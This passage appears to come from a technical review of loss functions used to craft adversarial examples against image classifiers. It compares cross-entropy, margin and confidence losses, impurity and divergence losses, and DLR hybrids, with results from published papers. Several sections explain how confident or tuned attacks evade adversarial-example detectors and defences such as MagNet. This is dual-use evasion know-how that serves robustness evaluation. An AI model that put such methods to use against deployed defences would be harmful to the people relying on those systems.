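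The third way, used in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), is to maximise the highest wrong-class probability without fixing a target. If k is the most probable wrong class, the gradient of p_k is p_k times the gradient of log p_k. At logits (5, 2, 1), for example, it is 0.047 times (−0.936, 0.953, −0.017). The attack moves in the same direction as targeted cross-entropy aimed at k. Under PGD, which ignores the gradient's length, the two losses differ only in that the target can change between steps.

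### When cross-entropy produces confident errors anyway

Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so it does not reward confidence in a wrong one. If the first class is the true one, the probabilities (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both give a loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.6. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy has no reason to prefer the second, although it gives the predicted wrong class a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.50.

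On ordinary networks, the errors are often confident anyway. The gradient pushes the most probable wrong class up hardest, so its lead over the other wrong classes tends to grow. At logits (5, 2, 1), the second class gets 2.7 times the push of the third. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and Dong, 2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that maximises the training loss. A detector that flagged low confidence had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning that almost every attacked image got a more confident prediction than almost every clean one. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would have caught these images, though an attacker could evade it by stopping earlier.

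Stutz and colleagues built a classifier on which the two goals separate. Their confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) teaches a network to be unsure about attacked images. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, the method searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest wrong-class probability and trains the network towards a mixed label:

λ · (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class)

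with λ = (1 − size of the perturbation/ε)^10. A perturbation of a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, and one of half the budget gives 0.001, so the network learns nearly even probabilities over most of the allowed region. In use, the classifier rejects any input whose highest probability is below a threshold, set so that it accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images.

The table shows the percentage of MNIST images with an error under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. With rejection, the percentage includes only images that the classifier accepts.

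| Network | Cross-entropy attack | Same, with rejection | Confidence attack | Same, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 6.7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| TRADES | 8.6 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| CCAT | 100 | 0.2 | 45.9 | 7.1 |

On the CCAT network, the cross-entropy attack caused an error on every image, but the threshold rejected nearly all of these errors. An evaluator who ran only that attack would report an error of 0.2% instead of 7.1%. On the networks trained with adversarial training and TRADES, the cross-entropy attack was slightly stronger even after rejection. These small differences are weak evidence that either attack is stronger, because the attacks had different resources (200 iterations with 50 restarts for cross-entropy, 1,000 iterations with 11 restarts for confidence).

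The confidence attack changed fewer than half of the CCAT network's predictions, probably because its loss, which scores a point by the highest probability given to any wrong class, is also misaligned with errors. With ten classes, a correct prediction that gives the true class 0.55 and a wrong class 0.45 scores 0.45. An error that gives the top wrong class 0.12 and every other class slightly less scores only 0.12. An attack that keeps the highest-scoring point would therefore choose the correct prediction over the error.

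The confidence loss was also hard to maximise on this network because it is nearly flat where the class probabilities are almost even. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Stutz and colleagues started the attack from the clean image and discarded any step that lowered the loss. The error after rejection was 5.0% with 200 iterations and 22.8% with 1,000. From a random start, it was only 5.2% even with 2,000 iterations. Taking the most confident result for each image across seven attacks and 84 restarts gave an error of 39.1%. On CIFAR-10, this worst-case error was 68.4%, against 62.7% for a comparable adversarially trained network that could also reject images.

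### Cross-entropy is faster, but its logits level off

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compares confident and ordinary losses on ImageNet. It uses targeted attacks of 250 iterations on a pretrained ResNet-50 to make 1,000 examples with each of four kinds of step. The first follows the gradient of cross-entropy, the second only the signs of that gradient, as PGD does, and the third the gradient of the target's logit alone. The fourth uses Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 20.

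The gradients of these losses have different lengths, so multiplying each by the same constant gives steps of different sizes. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every step had the same total absolute pixel change. The table gives the mean number of iterations before the classifier predicted the target.

| Step | Same multiplier | Same step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
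| Signs of cross-entropy | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, κ = 20 | 126 | 95 |

Using gradient signs looks fastest when the attacks share a common multiplier but is slowest when they take equal steps, so its apparent speed came from larger steps. With equal steps, plain cross-entropy was fastest and also needed the least total L2 perturbation to change the prediction. This comparison slightly disadvantages the sign method because the steps were equal only in L1, and spreading a fixed L1 total evenly over all pixels gives the shortest possible L2 step. Computing time hardly differed, with 250 iterations taking 5.6 seconds for cross-entropy and 5.8 for Carlini and Wagner's loss. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the slowness of the full Carlini–Wagner attack to its search for the smallest change.

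To see why cross-entropy starts fast, write the gradient of log p_t with respect to the image as

Σ p_j · (∇z_t − ∇z_j), summed over every class j other than the target

At the start, the original class r has almost all the probability, so the sum is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_r. The step therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's, whereas the target-logit loss only raises the target's. Carlini and Wagner's loss also starts with the gradient ∇z_t − ∇z_r, so this does not explain why it was slower. It may have been slower because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the logits of other classes can rise once the original class's has fallen. Cross-entropy lowers all of them in proportion to their probabilities, while Carlini and Wagner's loss lowers one at a time.

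Once the target is ahead, cross-entropy loses its advantage. The weights p_j add up to 1 − p_t, which is 0.1 when p_t is 0.9 and 0.0001 when p_t is 0.9999. With a single rival, 1 − p_t equals 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the target's lead in logits. If the attacker follows the unscaled gradient and the logits respond linearly, each step increases the lead by an amount roughly proportional to exp(−m). The lead then grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 logits. The gradient of Carlini and Wagner's loss does not shrink as the lead grows, so the lead rises steadily until it reaches κ.

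Fixing the step size would remove this slowdown in exact arithmetic, but in the equal-step experiment the logits still levelled off under both cross-entropy attacks, while the logit losses pushed them past that level. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the plateau to limited numerical precision. In single precision, once the target's lead over one rival passes about 17, rounding stops the attack from raising the target further, just as it can stop an attack from lowering a confident true class. Setting κ = 20 requires a lead of 20, which is past that point. A threshold on probabilities cannot distinguish a lead of 17 from a lead of 20, but a detector that reads logits or internal activations may.

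### Detectors that look for doubt

A high κ does the most damage to detectors that rely on errors having low confidence. Pang and colleagues compared Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack with a version at κ = 10. In both cases, the attacker did not know about the detector. One of the two detectors tested flagged low-confidence predictions. The other used kernel density, which measures how close an input's last-layer activations are to those of training images of the predicted class. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

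| Data and training loss | Attack | Distortion | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | ordinary | 0.65 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | κ = 10 | 0.93 | 0.000 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | κ = 10 | 1.81 | 0.002 | 0.918 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | ordinary | 8.63 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
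| MNIST, cross-entropy | κ = 10 | 13.70 | 0.000 | 0.911 |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | ordinary | 11.04 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | κ = 10 | 23.20 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

In all four pairs, setting κ to 10 took the confidence detector from nearly perfect to completely reversed. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, the extra confidence required 43% more distortion, yet the kernel-density detector did much worse. It rated the more distorted images as more normal, probably because a confident error lies deeper among the activations of the wrong class.

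Reverse cross-entropy is a training loss that Pang and colleagues designed to make such attacks harder. Its label assigns 0 to the true class and 1/(K − 1) to each of the other K − 1 classes, so the network learns to give the true class the lowest probability and the others equal probabilities. Changing the sign of every logit after training turns the network into a normal classifier, which gives the true class the highest probability and still gives the wrong classes equal ones. This did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 7.02%, compared with 7.13% for ordinary cross-entropy.

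When the wrong classes have similar probabilities, the detector can check whether they remain even, because an attack that raises one of them usually makes the rest less even. Pang and colleagues prove that if a clean image's wrong classes have exactly equal probabilities, an attacker who keeps the losing classes equal can cross the decision boundary only where all K classes have a probability of 1/K. The nearest such error therefore has the lowest possible confidence, and a confident one requires a larger change. In the experiment, κ = 10 multiplied the CIFAR-10 distortion by 2.4 on the reverse-trained network and by 1.4 on the ordinary one. Some of that difference could come from the scale of the logits, since the same κ may not be equally hard to reach on both networks.

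Reverse training was less effective against an attacker who knew about the kernel-density detector and added its score to the loss. On CIFAR-10, only 12% of that attacker's examples had a density below the training median, although their distortion was three times as high as on the ordinary network (3.89 versus 1.26). The attack used κ = 0, so a confidence check might still have caught them.

### Detectors that look for the perturbation

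Confident errors usually require larger changes to the image, which can make them easier to detect from the image itself. Ozbulak and colleagues trained new networks to tell genuine ImageNet pictures from attacked ones, using 50,000 attacked images per loss. When they trained and tested a ResNet-18 on one loss at a time, its accuracy was 79% for cross-entropy and 90% for Carlini and Wagner's loss at κ = 20. The much larger ResNet-152 scored 95% and 97%. With all four kinds of attack in the training set, the gap nearly vanished even for the ResNet-18, which detected 83% of the cross-entropy examples and 84% of the κ = 20 ones. The larger changes therefore helped mainly the weaker detectors, and only when they were trained on a single loss.

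These figures compare two losses at one value of κ, while *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) tests a range of values. The MagNet defence reconstructs each image, rejects it if the reconstruction differs too much, and otherwise classifies the reconstruction. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, it stopped more than 99% of attacks on MNIST for κ from 0 to 40, and more than 80% on CIFAR-10 for κ from 0 to 100. As κ rose, the detector caught more examples and the reconstruction repaired fewer. On CIFAR-10, the defence was weakest at intermediate κ, where the changes were large enough to survive reconstruction but often too small to trigger the detector.

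One of MagNet's detectors compares the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction. When the top logit has a large lead in both cases, both top probabilities are close to 1, so comparing them shows no difference. Meng therefore divided the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 40, a lead of 40 becomes a lead of 1. Small values of T worked better against low-confidence attacks and large values against high-confidence ones, so the CIFAR-10 version used both 10 and 40.

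In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) retrained MagNet but could not reproduce its results. They tested κ in steps of 5 over the same ranges. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at 10% on MNIST, with κ = 15, and at 52% on CIFAR-10, with κ = 20. Examples made with the highest κ are therefore not the hardest to detect, so an attacker facing such a defence should search over κ. Changing how the attack measured the size of the perturbation had a larger effect. Adding an L1 penalty to the same logit loss raised success to about 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, both at κ = 15.

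Attackers who know what kind of defence they face need little extra confidence. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner included reconstruction networks of their own in the loss and set κ to 1. They succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. A large κ mostly compensates for parts of the defence that the attacker has left out of the loss.

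A larger budget can have a similar effect to a larger κ, because it lets an attack continue past the decision boundary. Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, list detection rates for PGD on CIFAR-10 at L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, caught 8.2% of attacks at the smaller budget and 0.2% at the larger one. It flagged 5.07% of clean images, so at the larger budget it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. SFAD, a detector that uses the classifier's internal features, improved from 29.5% to 52.9%. Growing confidence is a plausible explanation for the drop in feature squeezing's detection rate, but the comparison does not measure confidence.

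Chyou and colleagues also propose a training loss that, like reverse cross-entropy, keeps the wrong-class logits similar to one another. Their detector flags an image mainly when its highest logit is too low, so an attack that raises a wrong-class logit is the most likely to defeat it. The detector caught 95.1% of PGD attacks at the smaller budget and 99% at the larger, with 2.5% false positives. When the researchers used PGD to raise wrong-class logits directly, the logits barely moved. But CCAT also looked strong against short attacks until Stutz and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 iterations from the clean image, so this detector needs a similar test.

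## What happens when the attack loss ignores the true label?

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and the confidence objectives refer to a particular class, either the true one or a target the attacker picked. An attacker can also use a loss that needs no label, only the classifier's probabilities. Impurity losses are largest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes. Divergence losses measure how far the prediction has moved from the one for the clean image. Granese and colleagues included one impurity loss and two divergence losses in *MEAD* and, to their knowledge, were the first to test detectors against attacks that use them.

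An impurity attack tends to stop near a decision boundary, possibly on the side where the classifier is still correct. A divergence attack has nearly the same objective as a cross-entropy attack if the classifier was almost certain about the clean image.

### Gini impurity and its origin

Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, p_1² + … + p_K². It equals 1 when one class has all the probability and 1/K when all K classes have equal shares. Gini impurity is usually 1 − S, but the attack loss in *MEAD* includes a square root:

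Gini loss = 1 − √S

Both forms fall as S rises, so they rank predictions in the same order and have the same maximisers. The square root multiplies the gradient by the positive factor 1/(2√S), so PGD with sign steps takes the same path with either form, apart from rounding.

The loss comes from research on when to trust a classifier. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) showed that the best possible test rejects a prediction when the true probability of an error on that input is above a threshold. That probability is unknown, so they approximated it from the classifier's own output. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and we label the image by drawing a class at random from them. The label is wrong with probability 1 − S, which is 0.121 for the running example, with logits (5, 2, 1) and probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017).

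They also proved that the true probability of an error lies between 1 − √S and 1 − S, with an allowance on both sides for inaccuracy in the classifier's probabilities. If the example's probabilities are exactly right, the allowance is zero and the bounds are 0.062 and 0.121. The true probability of an error is then 1 − 0.936, or 0.064, very close to the lower bound. *MEAD* uses the lower bound, 1 − √S, as its attack loss.

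One version of DOCTOR shifts every pixel value by 0.00035 before scoring an image, according to the sign of the score's gradient. As printed, the formula shifts pixels in the direction that increases the score, which makes it a single small FGSM step on Gini impurity. On CIFAR-10, this version rejected 13.9% of correct predictions when it caught 95% of errors, compared with 17.9% for the version without the step. An attacker can use the same gradient to create doubtful predictions.

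### Why the search stops near a boundary

The table compares three losses on six predictions for an image whose true class is the first. Logarithms are natural, and entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k.

| Prediction | Result | Gini loss | Entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | correct | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.066 |
| (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | correct | 0.253 | 0.787 | 0.329 |
| (0.45, 0.28, 0.27) | correct | 0.405 | 1.069 | 0.799 |
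| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | three-way tie | 0.423 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0.00) | error | 0.293 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | error | 0.040 | 0.196 | 3.912 |

With three classes, the highest possible Gini loss is 0.423, at the three-way tie. The confident error in the last row has a loss of only 0.040, less than the clean image's 0.062. An attack that moved from the clean image to that error would therefore succeed while lowering the loss.

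The gradient shows how the search turns back. For the usual form, 1 − S, the derivative with respect to the logit of class k is

2 · p_k · (S − p_k)

Ascent therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability is below S and lowers the logit of every class above it. S is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it can never exceed the largest of them. This means ascent never raises the predicted class's logit. Subtracting the derivatives for two classes gives the stronger result that ascent narrows the predicted class's lead over every other class with nonzero probability.

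Before the input crosses the decision boundary, the predicted class is the true one, so narrowing its lead helps the attacker. In the running example, the gradient of the Gini loss is (−0.057, 0.041, 0.016), almost parallel to the cross-entropy gradient of (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). Past the boundary, the predicted class is wrong, and narrowing its lead works against the attacker. At (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), the gradient is −0.038 for the second class and 0.019 for each of the others, so the attack lowers the wrong class it has reached and raises the other two, including the true one. Cross-entropy does not reverse in this way, because it lowers the true class whichever class is predicted.

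With two classes, the Gini loss depends only on the margin between the logits. It rises until the margin reaches zero and then falls. PGD therefore takes the same steps with the Gini loss as with cross-entropy until it crosses the boundary. Suppose the margin starts at −3 and each step changes it by 0.8. Under cross-entropy, the margin goes through −2.2, −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Under the Gini loss, it reaches 0.2 and then alternates between −0.6 and 0.2, so the attack produces an error after 40 steps but not after 41.

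Returning the point with the highest loss does not solve the problem. If the margin starts at −3.3 instead, the attack alternates between −0.1 and 0.7. The Gini loss is higher at −0.1 because that point is closer to a tie, so the attack would return a correctly classified image and discard the error it had already found at 0.7. Checking the prediction after every step prevents this. Smaller steps bring the search closer to the tie, but they do not determine which side it ends on.

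Cross-entropy is misaligned too, as the third and fifth rows of the table show, but a very low value still means the prediction is correct, and a very high value means it is wrong. Neither a very low nor a very high Gini loss shows whether the prediction is correct, because rearranging the probabilities among the classes does not change the loss. The predictions (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) both score 0.040, and a near-tie scores about 0.42 whichever class is slightly ahead.

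Increasing the budget changes the outcome less for the Gini loss than for cross-entropy. Once the attack can reach the boundary, a larger budget lets cross-entropy move the image deep into the wrong class's region, whereas the Gini loss is highest at a tie and falls beyond it. This fits the two-dimensional experiment in *MEAD*, where Gini attacks gathered at the boundary despite a budget about four times as large. However, the derivation describes only how the loss pushes the logits. In a real network, changing a pixel moves all the logits together, and a large enough step can carry the image well past a boundary before the gradient reverses.

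### Entropy gives more weight to unlikely classes

If the attacker can reach every possible prediction, entropy, like Gini impurity, is highest when all classes have equal probability. It also behaves like Gini impurity in that it falls again after the boundary when there are two classes, and its gradient narrows the predicted class's lead. *DOCTOR* (Granese et al.) connects the two measures through Rényi entropy of order 2, which in its standard form is −log S. This quantity has the same maximisers as Gini impurity and never exceeds ordinary entropy. In the running example, it is 0.129, while ordinary entropy is 0.274.

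The two losses can still disagree about predictions short of the maximum. In the table, entropy prefers the correct prediction (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) to the error (0.49, 0.51, 0.00), while the Gini loss prefers the error. The reason is that the logarithm keeps small probabilities from becoming negligible, whereas squaring makes them smaller still. The derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of class k is

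p_k · (−log p_k − entropy)

and the factor −log p_k is larger for less likely classes. At logits (5, 2, 1), entropy pushes the second class up 2.0 times as hard as the third. The ratio is 2.6 for the Gini loss and 2.7 for cross-entropy.

This difference grows with the number of classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives the true class 0.93 and spreads the remaining 0.07 evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 0.74, higher than the 0.69 of an even split between the true class and one rival. An attack that maximises entropy would rank the confident, correct prediction above a tie that the next step could turn into an error. The Gini loss is 0.07 for the confident prediction and 0.29 for the tie, so maximising it favours the tie. Entropy is therefore the worse substitute for the zero-one loss when there are many classes, although neither is a good one.

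### Two measures of how far a prediction has moved

Let q_1 to q_K be the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, which stay fixed during the attack, and p_1 to p_K its probabilities for the altered image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

It is zero when the two predictions are equal and grows without limit if the attack removes all the probability from a class that had some before.

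This loss was first used in training. In 2019, TRADES added a penalty to the cross-entropy on clean images, equal to the largest KL divergence that an attacker can cause within the budget. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, TRADES finds this value in practice with ten steps of PGD, maximizing KL where standard adversarial training maximizes cross-entropy.

The Fisher–Rao distance measures the same movement differently:

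FR = 2 · arccos( Σ √(q_k · p_k) )

The square roots of a prediction's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The sum in the formula is the cosine of the angle between two such points, and the distance is twice that angle. The distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to π for predictions that share no class with nonzero probability.

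Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, trained networks with the squared Fisher-Rao distance as the penalty and ran PGD on the distance itself. For two classes, they show that the distance depends only on the difference between the two classes' logits, as measured before and after the attack. A change of a given size in that difference produces the largest distance near the decision boundary, where it is most likely to change the prediction. By their formula, moving the difference from −0.5 to 0.5, across the boundary, gives a distance of 0.49, while moving it from −3 to −2 gives 0.27 and from −10 to −9 only 0.009.

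Because neither formula contains the true label, these attacks succeed by moving the classifier away from its original prediction. If that prediction was wrong, a successful attack may correct it and lower the error count, so evaluators should treat images that the classifier already gets wrong separately.

### Why the divergences nearly coincide with cross-entropy

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly, with y as the true class. KL splits into a part that depends on the altered prediction and a part that does not:

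KL = −Σ q_k log p_k − entropy of q

The second part is constant during the attack, and the first is cross-entropy with the clean prediction in place of the label. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) uses the same relation to compare standard adversarial training with TRADES. Standard adversarial training measures KL from a label that gives the true class all the probability, while the TRADES penalty measures it from the clean prediction.

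The difference between log p_y and log p_k equals the difference between the logits z_y and z_k, so one can rewrite KL as

KL = CE − (entropy of q) + Σ q_k · (z_y − z_k), summed over every wrong class k

where CE and the logits belong to the altered image. If the classifier was certain about the clean image, q_y is 1 and every other q_k is 0. The last two terms vanish, and KL equals cross-entropy exactly.

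Softmax never gives exact certainty, so suppose q_y = 1 − δ. The wrong classes then have a total probability of δ, and the absolute value of the last sum is at most δ times the largest absolute gap between the true-class logit and another logit. With δ = 0.001 and gaps of at most 20 within the budget, the sum is between −0.02 and 0.02. Up to a constant, KL and cross-entropy therefore differ by at most 0.02, and an image that maximises one comes within 0.04 of the maximum of the other. For comparison, a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69.

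The Fisher–Rao distance has a different scale but the same order. With a certain clean prediction, only the true class contributes to the sum, and since p_y = exp(−CE),

FR = 2 · arccos(√p_y) = 2 · arccos( exp(−CE/2) )

This rises whenever cross-entropy rises, as these values show:

| Probability of the true class after the attack | Cross-entropy and KL | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.936 | 0.066 | 0.511 |
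| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.571 |
| 0.02 | 3.912 | 2.858 |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | approaches 3.142 |

An increasing function of a loss has the same maximisers as the loss. Its gradient is a positive multiple of the original, here √(p_y/(1 − p_y)) times the cross-entropy gradient, so sign steps do not change either. The multiplier is about 1,000 when p_y is 0.999999, which partly offsets how much the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when predictions are confident. But if p_y rounds to 1, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and computing the multiplier means dividing by zero, so an implementation needs a safeguard.

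The approximation is looser for Fisher–Rao than for KL. The Fisher–Rao formula takes square roots of the wrong classes' probabilities, so those classes can add as much as √δ to the cosine. With δ = 0.001, that is about 0.03, or some thirty times δ. Still, if a classifier is nearly certain about clean images, a perfect search should find almost the same adversarial examples with all three losses. On such a classifier, adding KL and Fisher–Rao to a test that uses cross-entropy adds much less variety than one would expect from the number of losses. Gini impurity adds more because it leads the search to different examples.

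### Soft clean predictions

The argument fails when the classifier is unsure about the clean image. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), with the first class the true one, and the attacker can reach either of these two predictions:

| Prediction after the attack | Result | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | correct | 0.105 | 0.759 | 1.13 |
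| (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | error | 1.609 | 0.107 | 0.45 |

Cross-entropy leads to the error, but both divergences lead to the correct prediction because making an unsure classifier confident changes its output more than reversing a narrow lead between classes. An attacker who used KL here would make the classifier more certain of the right answer.

Such predictions are most likely on networks with small logits, such as the hypersphere-embedding network in Yu and Xu's experiments. Robust training can also produce them, because penalizing changes in the prediction discourages sharp responses to the input. Divergence and cross-entropy attacks are therefore least interchangeable on some of the networks whose robustness researchers most want to measure.

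Training experiments give only indirect evidence of how much this matters. Picot and colleagues compared networks trained with the two divergences on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.45% with Fisher–Rao and 50.47% with KL. This difference is small and may not come from the divergence, because the Fisher–Rao penalty had a weight of 12 and the KL penalty a weight of 6. The paper also proves that KL is about half the squared Fisher–Rao distance near the clean prediction, so the Fisher–Rao penalty was about four times as strong there.

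*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared several losses for the attack used during training, including cross-entropy, KL divergence and the margin loss. Training against margin-loss attacks caused noticeable gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become uninformative, so gradient attacks fail but other attacks can still succeed. An attack loss that is effective for finding errors in a trained network may therefore not be a good choice for adversarial training.

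### Why divergence attacks need a random start

At the clean image, the altered and clean predictions are the same, so both divergences are zero, their lowest possible value. The derivative of KL with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − q_k, which is zero for every class, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. The Fisher–Rao distance has a kink at the clean prediction, like the absolute value function at zero, so it has no gradient there. Squaring it removes the kink but makes the gradient zero.

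FGSM and the basic iterative method both compute their first gradient at the clean image, where the gradient of the KL loss is zero. In exact arithmetic, either attack would therefore return the image unchanged if it maximised KL. In practice, rounding errors may make some gradient entries nonzero, but their signs carry little information about how to cause a misclassification. PGD avoids the problem by adding random noise before the first step.

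Another difficulty is that the random start determines whether the attack raises or lowers the wrong class's probability. Take a two-class classifier with a clean prediction of (0.999, 0.001), where the second class is wrong. If the noise changes this to (0.9988, 0.0012), the KL derivative for the wrong class is 0.0002, and the attack raises that class's probability further. If the noise changes it to (0.9992, 0.0008), the derivative is −0.0002, and the attack lowers it further. The cross-entropy derivative for the wrong class is positive in both cases.

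An attack that starts by making the model more confident in its clean prediction can end at a poor local maximum. If it reaches (0.99999, 0.00001), for instance, KL is only 0.004, whereas a confident error at (0.001, 0.999) would give 6.9. Gradient ascent does not move towards that error because small steps in that direction would at first lower KL. The Fisher–Rao distance has the same problem, since it also rises on both sides of the clean prediction.

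This is consistent with the proof that the losses nearly coincide, because the proof compares their values across the whole budget, where a difference of a few thousandths hardly affects the maximum. But close to a confident clean prediction, cross-entropy varies by only about a thousandth, so the same difference is enough to reverse the direction of ascent. A search can therefore end in different places depending on the loss, even if the losses have almost the same maximisers.

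If a network responds roughly linearly to small noise, about half of all random starts on a two-class task will fall on the wrong side. With more classes, the noise may lower the probability of one wrong class and raise that of another, which gives the attack another route to an error. Bad starts could be one reason why divergence attacks in *MEAD* fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier less often than cross-entropy attacks. One could check whether many of the failed attacks raised the probability of the class that the classifier first predicted, as this explanation implies. Several random restarts would help, since with even odds only 1 in 32 images would have five bad starts. A simpler remedy is to take the first few steps with cross-entropy and switch to the divergence once the true class has clearly lost probability.

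## How much does the choice of loss change attack success?

Replacing cross-entropy with a better loss usually lowers measured robust accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points under an L∞ budget on networks trained to withstand attacks. On ordinary networks, attacks using cross-entropy fool the classifier on nearly every image once the budget is large enough, and some alternative losses succeed far less often.

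### One optimiser, several losses

Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran APGD for 100 steps on six WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, all trained with the same method. A label such as 28-10 gives a network's depth and width. They tested cross-entropy, DLR and three hybrids of the two. Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient at the starting point and DLR for every later step, while variant B does the reverse. Variant A+ is variant A with a few extra steps before switching to DLR.

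The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Data set and network | Classes | CE | B | DLR | A | A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 10 | 70.28 | 69.55 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 10 | 73.48 | 72.88 | 71.61 | 71.01 | 70.74 | 70.73 |
| SVHN, 28-10 | 10 | 68.27 | 67.51 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
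| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 100 | 44.06 | 43.01 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 100 | 48.12 | 47.19 | 43.92 | 43.14 | 42.88 | 42.70 |
| TinyImageNet, 28-10 | 200 | 37.43 | 36.45 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

Changing the loss in an untargeted attack adds almost no time. On the smaller CIFAR-100 network, every untargeted attack took between 213 and 216 seconds, whereas the targeted attack took 1,241. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, A+ took about a seventh of the targeted attack's time and came within 0.15 points of its success rate, a difference of 15 of the 10,000 test images. The gap was largest on SVHN, where A+ was 0.70 points behind.

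The time saving depends on the number of restarts. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked four more networks with five restarts, A+ was again within 0.16 points of the targeted attack but took more than half as much time. The loss mattered much less under L2 budgets, where cross-entropy and targeted DLR differed by only about 0.8 points on two CIFAR-10 networks.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, counting an image as robust only if it withstood both. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.20 points compared with the targeted attack alone. Targeted DLR therefore misses very few of the errors that the untargeted attacks find, and the main benefit of a better untargeted loss is that it can measure robust accuracy faster.

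The extra steps in A+ use a loss that looks as if it should help the classifier. It is targeted DLR with its sign reversed, and its target is the class that currently ranks tenth:

(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The numerator grows when the true class gets further ahead of the tenth, but the denominator changes the direction of the attack. Suppose the top four logits are (5, 2, 1, 0), with the true class first, and the tenth is −3. The gradient is about −0.17 for the true class, 0 for the second, 0.20 for the third and fourth, and −0.22 for the tenth. The attack therefore lowers the true class and raises two rivals that ordinary DLR would not raise. The attack switches to DLR when the tenth-ranked classes stop changing much from step to step. The gain over variant A was 0.04 to 0.39 points.

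### Why cross-entropy should come first

Variant A was stronger than variant B on all six networks, by 1.9 to 5.0 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy suits the start of the attack and DLR the main search. However, their comparison changes how often each loss is used as well as the order. Variant A takes one gradient from cross-entropy and the rest from DLR, while variant B takes one from DLR and the rest from cross-entropy. Unsurprisingly, B performs much like plain cross-entropy.

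In an older experiment, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) ran PGD for 100 steps with a fixed step size and changed the loss halfway through. On each of 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the reverse order, by 0.5 points on average. With the margin loss in place of DLR, the average difference was 0.4 points. Order therefore matters, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the difference between variants A and B.

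This order may work because of the shapes of the losses. Maximizing cross-entropy raises the scores of all the rival classes, which is useful early on, when several might still overtake the true class. DLR and the margin loss focus on the nearest rival, whose score decides the outcome near the boundary. Finishing with one of them also means the search ends on a loss that is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

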